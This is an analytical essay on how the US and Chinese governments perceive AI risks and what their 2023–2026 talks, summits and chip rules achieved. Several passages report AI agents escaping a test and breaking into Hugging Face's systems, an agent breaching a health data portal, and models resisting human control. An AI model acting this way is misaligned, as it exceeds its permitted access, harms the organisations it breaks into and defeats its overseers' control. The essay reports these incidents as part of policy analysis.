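In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history published by Transformer, dates American fear of losing an AI race with China to the same year. Sam Altman of OpenAI was already telling US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. One official later concluded that Altman's story was a sales pitch.

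The United States turned its fear of China into policy in stages. The first Trump administration began restricting Chinese access to advanced chips in 2020. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said China's plans and progress should concern all Americans. The Biden administration imposed much broader controls on chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. After ChatGPT came out the next month, senior officials increasingly worried that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others permanently.

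The Biden administration worried about the dangers of AI itself as well as about China. Its October 2023 executive order required developers to report their largest training runs and directed agencies to study whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Days later, the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that AI could do catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control, as Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) recount in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*.

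Chinese regulators had concentrated on the information the public might get from AI. Rules issued from 2021 onwards required companies to file with the internet regulator any algorithm that could sway opinion or mobilize people, along with a security assessment. In 2024, the Chinese standards committee TC260 mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in one version of a safety standard but removed the reference from a later draft. When the two governments met that May, the Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic, according to four participants who spoke to the Los Angeles Times.

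Chinese official language changed soon afterwards. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for oversight systems to keep AI safe. In September TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework, whose list of future risks included an AI that acquires resources, copies itself and tries to seize control from humans.

American officials then moved away from emphasizing the dangers of AI. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and weeks later Vice President JD Vance said the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 began by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance. But the administration kept the government's AI Safety Institute, so its language changed more than its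 institutions did.

Premier Li Qiang announced China's own action plan in Shanghai the same month and called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable. A Chinese participant at a meeting there complained that the first line of the American plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails. A year earlier, American officials had been trying to interest their Chinese counterparts in the danger of runaway AI.

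### Comparing forty-four documents

In April 2024, Siddiqui and colleagues collected 30 Chinese and 14 American texts, which they compared to test how far the two countries' concerns overlapped. They took government documents from a policy database and a report by Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, and added company white papers and technical papers on new models. Most of the texts dated from 2023 or later. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side was telling its domestic audience.

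Researchers who could read both languages went through the texts line by line and marked 430 passages about eight kinds of risk and a longer list of ways to govern AI. They called an overlap strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of the material showed different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
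|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users not knowing how a system works; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing interested groups together |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; opaque models; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Testing; outside audits; registration; watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; trial schemes |

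The scale had no grade for a risk that one side ignored. The two risks with strong overlap are also matters of ordinary product quality, so a government could worry about both without thinking AI more dangerous than a badly made car.

The dangers most relevant to great-power coordination all fall under "dangerous capabilities", a category where agreement was graded moderate overall but varied widely from one danger to another. Agreement was quite strong on chemical and biological weapons, though American texts mentioned them more often. Both sides recognized that AI could write malicious software, but US officials also worried that it could improve a rival's cyber forces. American companies discussed AI's power to persuade far more than Chinese companies did. Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in China about systems that copy themselves or evade human control, but much more in the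 United States.

Even when both sides named the same danger, they could mean different things by it. A Chinese research institute linked to the state tested models for information about hazardous chemicals, but classed this as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's order focused on how much an AI system would add to what an attacker could already find on the internet. A model that refuses to give a recipe for nerve gas but would help a chemist work out why his last batch had failed might pass the Chinese test, though it ought to fail the American one. Translation adds to the problem because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. An official who promises AI *anquan* may be thinking of a model that escapes its operators, a foreign hacker or a banned political opinion.

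The eight risks compared did not include the danger of the other country getting ahead, which is the threat that has most affected policy. The comparison therefore could not measure disagreement about that threat, although the weak overlap on controls over computing power may be a sign of such disagreement.

The mix of sources also makes the two sides hard to compare. Companies produced 115 of the 241 Chinese passages, while the US executive branch produced 161 of the 189 American ones. Many of those 161 came from the Biden order, which Trump revoked before the study appeared. Two researchers graded each overlap and settled their disagreements by discussion, but they did not measure how often independent coders would agree. The study is best read as a record of the vocabulary in use in early 2024, before TC260's framework and Trump's return.

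### Is China racing to build AGI?

American fear of China depends heavily on what China is trying to build. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China did not appear to be racing to AGI. They wrote that most influential Chinese policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent or that current methods were enough to reach it. China's leaders had not made AGI a national goal, and there was no sign of a huge state project to build it. The government was instead trying to spread AI through the economy, in the hope of reducing China's dependence on cheap exports.

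Other evidence also suggests that China is not racing to build AGI. The AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for spreading AI, does not mention AGI, and Transformer reports that the government has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, Kulacki (2025) quotes no documents but reports that an unnamed expert from a leading Chinese university said AGI interested some people in China but was not driving Party policy.

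These sources are less independent than they look. Loke also worked on the document comparison, and Transformer based much of its history on the paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote.

The best contrary evidence concerns Chinese companies. Kulacki's expert said that the big companies were pursuing AGI, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that China had not fallen behind by choice. Leaders of its top laboratories complained that they lacked computing power, and some said they might never catch up with the Americans, which suggests that they wanted to win the race.

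Official wording has also shifted a little. China's latest Five-Year Plan, issued in March 2026, mentions exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence". According to Transformer, the phrase is too cautious to show commitment to any particular approach. The Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that outthinks people. Lu Chuanying, a political scientist at Tongji University, describes Chinese policy in those terms in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). He thinks the United States treats AGI as the goal of innovation while China treats it as something like infrastructure, though he still calls China's approach a path to AGI.

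Some Americans suspect that China's emphasis on practical uses of AI is a cover for what Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, described as "an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere". The Soviet Union did hide dozens of biological weapons sites behind civilian research. But an AGI project on the American model would be harder to hide, because it would need enormous numbers of scarce chips and a great deal of electricity.

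Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are probably right about government policy up to 2025. It is much less clear what Chinese leaders would do with more chips. A government that cared only about factories and robots would spend its limited computing power on them, but so might one that wanted AGI and knew it had too few chips to build it. Export controls therefore make it harder for Washington to learn which kind of government it is facing. China could also reach AGI without a national plan, since American companies are trying to build it without one.

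### Armies, chips and the fear of containment

The American and Chinese armed forces both want AI, whatever their governments think of AGI. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the collection by Xiao and colleagues, writes that Xi Jinping has repeatedly told the People's Liberation Army to speed up "intelligentization", the spread of AI through its forces. Qi says each side invests for fear of falling behind, and that they could "win the race but lose security". But he thinks both are seeking changes that favour themselves as well as protection. If he is right, the two armies are closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to a trust dilemma, and reassurance alone would not stop them from racing.

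Qi is especially concerned that AI could help the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear missiles, and that the weaker side might then feel pressure to fire them before it lost them. He doesn't say which country he has in mind, but China has far fewer warheads than the United States, so its planners have reason to worry about losing their deterrent. American officials worry instead about losing a lead. Qi was writing in English for a project that includes American experts, so his essay is only indirect evidence of what Chinese officers believe.

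Chinese officials also suspect that American safety proposals are meant to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that they naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026), he recalls that the two governments took more than a year to agree on one sentence about keeping nuclear weapons under human control, an idea that hardly anyone opposes. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University blames talk of a race for encouraging each government to treat even the other's precautions as strategic moves.

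The suspicion has some basis, because American officials and companies often propose safety cooperation and chip restrictions together. In the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society said the Chinese question is what cooperation would look like if Washington wants help with safety while denying China advanced chips. The suspicion is also useful to Beijing, because a government that calls every limit a trap can avoid saying which limits it would accept. The Los Angeles Times suggested in May that Chinese negotiators might also stress how far behind they were to win concessions, a pattern it saw in earlier dealings with Washington.

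### Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, introduced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release. The model was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software that people in industry and government saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon. US officials told the Los Angeles Times in May that alarm in Washington and Beijing had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel for AI. Sullivan said that the Trump administration had shown little interest in the subject until a few weeks earlier.

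The evidence for a change of mind is stronger for the United States than for China. In June Trump signed an order asking agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. The order concentrates on cybersecurity and rejects compulsory licensing, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by GCSP, a security institute in Geneva. Even so, the order was a considerable change for a government whose vice president had mocked concerns about AI safety.

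The claim that Mythos alarmed Beijing comes mainly from American officials. Remler described a different reaction among Chinese technologists, many of whom admired the model "to the point of despair" after learning how far ahead the Americans were. One event can therefore make people in one country fear a technology and people in the other fear a rival, and an official who sees alarm in both countries may mistake it for agreement.

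In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) points out that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the attack. It concludes that agents are becoming better able to act on their own and that countries need each other's help when agents fail.

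The break-in was more direct evidence of a shared hazard than anything in the governments' documents. The agents' owner had not ordered the attack, and the victim was another company in the American AI industry. But it is hard to find a change in Chinese policy that followed from it. Xi told a conference in Shanghai that month to "ensure that AI is always under human control", and devoted one of the four parts of his speech to safety. Xiao does not connect the speech with the break-in, and Xi's government had been using similar language since at least the previous summer.

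Within China, experts and officials may also have different fears. Xiao writes that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai have recently discussed AGI in public and stressed safety testing. In 2024, at one of a series of unofficial meetings, American and Chinese scientists agreed on "red lines" that AI should never cross, including copying itself without permission and deceiving regulators. But according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, has warned that misuse of AI could threaten political security and ideological stability, as well as critical infrastructure. A scientist and a security minister can both call for AI to remain controllable, but the minister also wants to prevent it from undermining the Party's authority.

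### Why both governments rejected a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down so that safety work could catch up. He warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Altman and Elon Musk supported the call for more caution, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. Before these executives warned about their own products, their companies had spent years warning about China.

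In the same essay, Amodei still warned that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, and he asked the US government to keep restricting sales of advanced chips. He also said a global slowdown would require China's cooperation.

Beijing answered within two days. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a Cold War playbook full of plans to contain China. In the Los Angeles Times's account, neither response addressed whether a swarm of agents could take over the internet. The ministry might doubt that the danger is real, or it might accept the danger and object only to the essay's remedy, so it is hard to tell from this exchange how likely Chinese leaders think loss of control is.

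Trump rejected a slowdown too. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, he said the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". According to Axios, he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. When he met Xi later that month, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

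Neither government liked the idea, and each had reason to object even if it believed everything Amodei says about the danger. Suppose American AI is seven months ahead, the figure assumed in one of the treaty proposals discussed in the first section. If both countries halved their pace, China would need fourteen months instead of seven to reach today's American level. Beijing could object that this would make the American lead last longer. If only the United States halved its pace, China would catch up after fourteen months and then overtake it, which Washington would have reason to oppose. Soviet negotiators had an objection similar to Beijing's in 1967, when a freeze on missiles would have left them well behind.

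A government that feared loss of control enough would accept either arrangement. Both refusals therefore show that the two governments do not yet fear loss of control more than they fear falling behind, though both may still consider it a serious hazard.

### Which fears have moved closer

The two governments' views are closest on the danger of terrorists and other third parties using AI. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from such groups. The chair of the July conference in Shanghai called for cooperation against the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and criminal networks. Both sides had already named chemical and biological weapons in the documents of 2023 and 2024, though with different emphasis.

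The United States and China disagree about how third parties might get the technology. Beijing promotes models that anyone can download, which it sees as benefiting poorer countries. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. It also accused them of deliberately removing the original models' safeguards in the process. In September the FBI and two other US agencies made a similar accusation, and China's Commerce Ministry replied that many AI companies used distillation and that Washington wanted a monopoly. A joint effort to keep AI from terrorists could easily turn into an argument about whether Chinese companies are supplying them.

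The two governments describe loss of control over AI in more similar terms than they did in 2024, but neither has done much that would make sense only if it believed in the danger. GCSP's article claims that the major powers are converging on four extreme risks, including highly autonomous systems that their operators cannot control, though it concedes that this risk is the most debated of the four. Some of its evidence comes from a draft American bill and a Shanghai laboratory's testing rules, neither of which commits a government. The article adds that South Korea, China and the drafters of the American bill have all chosen similar amounts of computing power to define a very advanced model. These similar thresholds suggest agreement about which models to watch, but they don't show that the countries are watching for the same dangers.

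The leaders' latest statements leave the same uncertainty. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. China's official news agency reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Human involvement in each military decision protects against a commander who trusts a machine too much, but not against a model that breaks out of a test, as OpenAI's agents did.

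Neither country has become less afraid of the other. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on the technology behind Chinese AI and Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The distrust has also spread to AI security. Xiao reports that the United States has restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots on cybersecurity grounds. A Chinese government database listed a flaw in Claude as a backdoor, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model.

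These actions are better evidence than speeches because they require sacrifice. American chip companies lose sales under the export controls, and Chinese developers make do with less computing power while China builds its own chip industry. Neither government has given up anything comparable to avoid losing control of AI. China does make its companies file algorithms and test models before release, but much of that testing is about political content, so it is stronger evidence that the government fears for the Party's authority than that it fears losing control of AI.

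Judgements about China are also less certain than judgements about the United States. American officials leak, resign and contradict each other in public, and they have argued openly over whether AGI is close and whether to sell chips to China. Outsiders know the Chinese government's views mainly from speeches, published plans and academics such as Xiao and Qi, who write partly for foreigners. The Soviet biological weapons programme showed that a closed government can sign a treaty, deny breaking it and keep its own foreign ministry in the dark. But secrecy does not always hide a different opinion. In the American files on Soviet missile defence, Kosygin's private remarks were as firm as his public ones.

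If Beijing made a leading Chinese company delay a profitable model because the model had resisted human control in a test, outsiders would have good reason to think that Chinese leaders feared the shared hazard. Such an order would be stronger evidence than another speech. The same would be true of an order from Washington, since American companies decided on their own to pause training after the 2026 incidents.

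## Talks between the United States and China on AI, 2023–2026

The United States and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in November 2023. Over the next three years they agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and promised each other a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. American officials also claim that the two countries reached an understanding about military AI in general, but the Chinese account of the same meeting does not include it.

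### Woodside, Geneva and Peru

President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced that the two countries needed an emergency channel for AI, and they authorized talks that began in Geneva in May 2024. The Chinese delegates there described American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls.

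Xi may still have been sincere at Woodside. A government can want an emergency line without believing in runaway AI, because the line would also help if a hacker or a faulty program caused a crisis. The delegates may also have seen a chance to bargain, since the Americans wanted to discuss safety and China wanted chips. The newspaper names only American officials, so it is hard to know how the Chinese side saw the meeting.

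Biden and Xi met again in Peru in November 2024, but reports differ on what they agreed about AI and nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times writes that they agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, they agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Command and control also includes the satellites, radars and software that tell leaders whether an attack has begun, so a government could use AI to analyse warnings and still keep a promise that covers only the decision to use the weapons. Stanislav Petrov was assessing such warnings in 1983 when he doubted a false missile alert from the Soviet system.

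Biden's adviser Jake Sullivan remembered a single sentence about human control, which fits the narrower version. The promise is about conduct, and neither side can check whether the other keeps it. It probably didn't require either government to change its plans. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal" because it showed the two countries could agree on something about AI.

### The talks lapse and resume

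Sullivan urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the talks, but found them uninterested. American officials returned to the idea of an emergency channel about eighteen months later, in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic introduced Mythos. A few days before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May, a senior official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel for AI like those it had with China on other sensitive subjects. What form the channel would take and how formal it would be were still undecided.

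The idea had little support in Washington beyond the White House. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers backed formal talks with China on governing AI. He said they saw a winner-takes-all race that the United States had to win.

The Beijing summit of 13–15 May did not produce a detailed agreement on AI. Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited it with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue between the two governments. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, which presents the views of American and Chinese specialists, was more cautious and described the promise of the new consultation channels as uncertain.

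Both governments had other priorities in Beijing. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, judged that they mainly wanted to preserve their 2025 economic truce, and noted that Washington announced no new tariffs or export controls. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) suggests that Xi was trying to extend the truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls while China dealt with economic problems at home. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) presented the visit as a success for American workers, farmers and industry.

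Experts outside government in both countries were also discussing the shared dangers of AI through an informal network of think tanks and universities, according to *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026), which appeared shortly before the leaders met again in September. Under Emanuel Adler's theory, such contacts should move the two governments closer together. They may have supplied ideas for the official talks, but they probably did not cause the change in Washington, since it came so soon after the release of a particular model.

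### What the two governments agreed in Washington

Xi visited Washington for three days in September 2026. The two governments agreed to continue a dialogue on advanced AI and to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts saw no major breakthrough, but thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

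The same summit extended the tariff truce. *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (The News International, 2026) reports that a new Board of Trade was to recommend lower tariffs on up to $30 billion of goods in each direction, and that China promised to buy American coal. Some analysts thought the AI channel would matter more in the long term than any of these trade measures.

The two governments' announcements of the dialogue and the channel were almost identical, but China's separate account of the talks emphasized misuse. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, reports that Xi told Trump they could continue the AI dialogue and jointly prevent the technology's "misuse and abuse". An AI incident, unlike misuse, can happen without anyone intending harm. An incident channel would help the two governments explain an accident to each other, but would do little to keep AI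 away from terrorists. The dialogue could cover both dangers, but the difference in emphasis also lets each government treat it as a dialogue about the danger it prefers to discuss.

### The dispute over "super intelligence"

According to CBS News, the White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". But the Chinese announcement still used "AI", and so did China's account of the leaders' next meeting, in November. After that meeting, Trump said Xi liked his term, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He also said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

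Because American officials use "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, they no longer have the usual word for a system that greatly exceeds human abilities. If a treaty draft said "SI", a Chinese diplomat could think it covered face recognition, while an American researcher could think it covered machines that might escape human control.

The dispute probably doesn't matter much for an emergency channel, because two governments can report a break-in to each other without agreeing on what to call the program responsible. A ban on developing superintelligence, however, would have to define it, and Trump's account suggests that the leaders have not tried to agree on a definition.

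Beijing has not explained why it avoids the term. It may see no reason to rename the technology. It may also dislike the suggestion that both countries are racing towards a superhuman machine, since its own plans emphasize practical uses.

### What an incident channel needs

Paul Triolo put domestic reporting rules first and an agreed threshold second, because a government can only report incidents it knows about. He told VOA, a US government-funded broadcaster, that the channel would probably also need its own technical staff, in either existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies.

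Experts disagree about the threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, for example if an AI accidentally launched a cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

The choice of threshold would affect which incidents the two governments report to each other. The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, an American company, in July 2026 would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. That breach would probably meet neither threshold, because it happened in a third country and did not close a hospital. A low threshold would give both governments early warning, but it could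 also make serious reports harder to spot among trivial ones and reveal many embarrassing corporate incidents to a rival.

Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, divides possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. The government whose systems are affected may not be able to tell which it is facing. The channel would mainly help it find out, so reports sent through it have to be believable.

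Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company, and officials in Beijing think an accident and an attack are equally likely. If it was an accident, they think there is a 90% chance that Washington would call to say so. But a false explanation is easy to give, so they think there is a 60% chance that Washington would make the same call after an attack. With these invented numbers, a call raises Beijing's estimate that the break-in was an accident only from 50% to 60%.

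If Washington has to send technical records that are hard to fake, and Beijing therefore expects a convincing report after only 10% of attacks, the same call would raise Beijing's estimate to 90%. But such records may reveal how the agent got in, which the Chinese armed forces could learn from. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in weapons inspections.

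A trusted channel also makes silence more alarming. In the version with technical records, Beijing would put the chance of an attack at 90% if Washington did not call, but Washington might not have called because the American company had not yet told it. Rules requiring companies to report to their own governments therefore have to work before either side starts to rely on the channel.

Someone must also decide who hears about an incident. Sisson said that both countries' leaders should hear quickly about any incident that affected nuclear command or similarly critical systems. Specialists could probably handle lesser incidents directly with each other.

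Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, suspected that the September results were already nearly as much as relations between the two countries could support. He said the American lead was small enough for China to think it could catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation. But he thought the dialogue could still help both governments understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of CSET at Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was to start discussing how each country saw the risks.

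### A speech and a chip rule

On 10 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York what the administration expected from the new dialogue. The Straits Times reports that he wanted it to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Such an exchange would go further than an emergency line, because it could show each side what the other considers dangerous. Bessent also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

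Six days later the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around its export controls by renting American chips abroad. The rule requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide a Chinese company with more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence, and Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says officials will decide applications case by case.

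The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that companies will pass them on. American companies are exempt if they report on their shipments. Lawyers expected the whole rule to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen.

Bessent's Treasury Department took part in both the talks and the new export restrictions on AI chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Commerce Department to release it. The Treasury's role in both probably strengthens the Chinese suspicion that American safety proposals are a trap.

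The rule may instead have come out of an argument within the administration and simply been ready that week, rather than being timed as a message to Xi. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* connects the rule with growing scrutiny of whether Nvidia chips had reached China through Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Megaspeed says it follows American rules. Bessent had said that four government agencies wanted to put the company on a trade blacklist, but the Commerce Department had not done so. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours selling chips to China, while Bessent is more hawkish.

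China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xi did not cancel the meeting or withdraw from the AI talks.

The rule may make a future agreement slightly easier to verify. Chip suppliers must now keep records of the checks that foreign data centres make on who owns and controls their customers, and the limit applies to linked data centres together. A treaty that capped the computing power used to train AI would need this kind of information. But the records cover Chinese companies abroad and contain little about American laboratories, so Beijing would probably regard them as espionage or containment unless it got equivalent information about the United States.

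### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, and China published an account the same day. Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Xi's sentence on AI did not mention military operations. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) adds that the two sides would draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability".

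Bessent was more specific on CNBC the next day, saying the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

His two versions would allow very different weapons. If a general approves an attack and then releases drones that choose their own targets, the attack satisfies the narrower version because a human was involved in launching the operation, but it breaks the wider one because no human took part in deciding whom to strike. The Czech report raises the same question of whether approving an operation is enough or a commander must confirm each attack. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge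 of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

No written statement from the talks includes the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The leaders were willing to put other commitments in writing. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Russian president Vladimir Putin issued a declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). But that wording repeats an old formula, so it is easier to approve quickly than a new rule about military AI.

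Xi may have agreed to everything Bessent described and preferred not to publicize it, or Bessent may have presented a general remark about human control as a promise about military operations. American officials had already claimed more agreement on the term "super intelligence" than Beijing would confirm, which is a reason for caution. But Xi had accepted the rule for nuclear weapons two years earlier, so it would not be a complete surprise if he accepted a wider one. Until China confirms the understanding, it is best treated as an American claim.

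An unclear promise could do harm in a crisis. If a Chinese drone fired on an American ship, officers in Washington might assume that a person had ordered it, because they believed Xi had promised that people would make such decisions, while Chinese commanders might not know of any such promise. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. He warned that unless both sides define which decisions must remain with people, commanders under pressure will come to rely on AI recommendations.

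Trump's statements that week seemed to conflict. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). On 20 November he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", and said the trouble with super intelligence was that "it may be too super". According to KJZZ, he gave no details or date for the guardrails. He may have meant that he would accept a deal between two countries but not global rules. At the same press conference he repeated his September claim that whoever wins the technology wins.

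Neither Xi's sentence on AI nor Bessent's interview, as The Straits Times reported it, mentioned the exchange of testing methods that Bessent had promised on 10 November. Before the summit, experts had told VOA that a modest exchange about recent incidents and each side's view of the risks would count as a success. The published accounts do not show that the Shenzhen summit met that standard.

### Fear, summits or trade?

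None of these meetings limited what either country may develop or deploy.

| Meeting | Result on AI | Grade of coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Officials to hold talks | None yet |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing agreed | None |
| Peru, November 2024 | Humans to control the use of nuclear weapons | Rule of conduct |
| Beijing, May 2026 | AI becomes part of the two governments' dialogue | None yet |
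| Washington, September 2026 | Continued dialogue and an incident channel | Emergency channel, promised |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans to take part in major military operations, on Bessent's account | Rule of conduct, unwritten |

The closest thing to a limit on development is the American chip rule, which Washington imposed without China's consent. The rule of conduct on nuclear weapons came almost two years before the promise of an incident channel, although an emergency channel is usually less demanding. It is easy to accept a ban on something neither side intends to do, while a working channel needs staff, reporting laws and some willingness to admit mistakes.

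Shared fear could explain why the talks resumed in 2026. American officials became interested after Mythos, and the two governments promised an incident channel about two months after the Hugging Face break-in. But the evidence of fear is much stronger for the American side. Chinese negotiators had wanted an emergency channel in 2023 and dismissed runaway AI in 2024, so their support for a channel in 2026 doesn't show they had changed their minds about the danger. A worried American government and a Chinese government with no objection would have been enough to produce the September agreement.

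Summit politics better explains the timing and vagueness of the results. Every result in the table came from a meeting of the two presidents, whereas officials meeting without them in Geneva agreed on nothing. Leaders need something to announce, and a promise of further talks is easy to prepare. Their trade announcements were vague too. The Straits Times reports that initial accounts of the Shenzhen meeting gave no starting date for the tariff cuts agreed through the Board of Trade. However, one failed meeting in Geneva is a small sample, and presidents often announce what their officials have spent months negotiating.

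Xi repeated his call for coordination three days after the rule of 16 November, which suggests that China was not trading cooperation on AI safety for chips. He may have been bargaining for something larger. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told The Straits Times that Beijing saw Trump as its best hope of stopping further export controls, because the pressure for them came from divisions within his administration. Friendly words about AI were also an easy way to protect the trade truce, which was due to expire on 10 January 2027.

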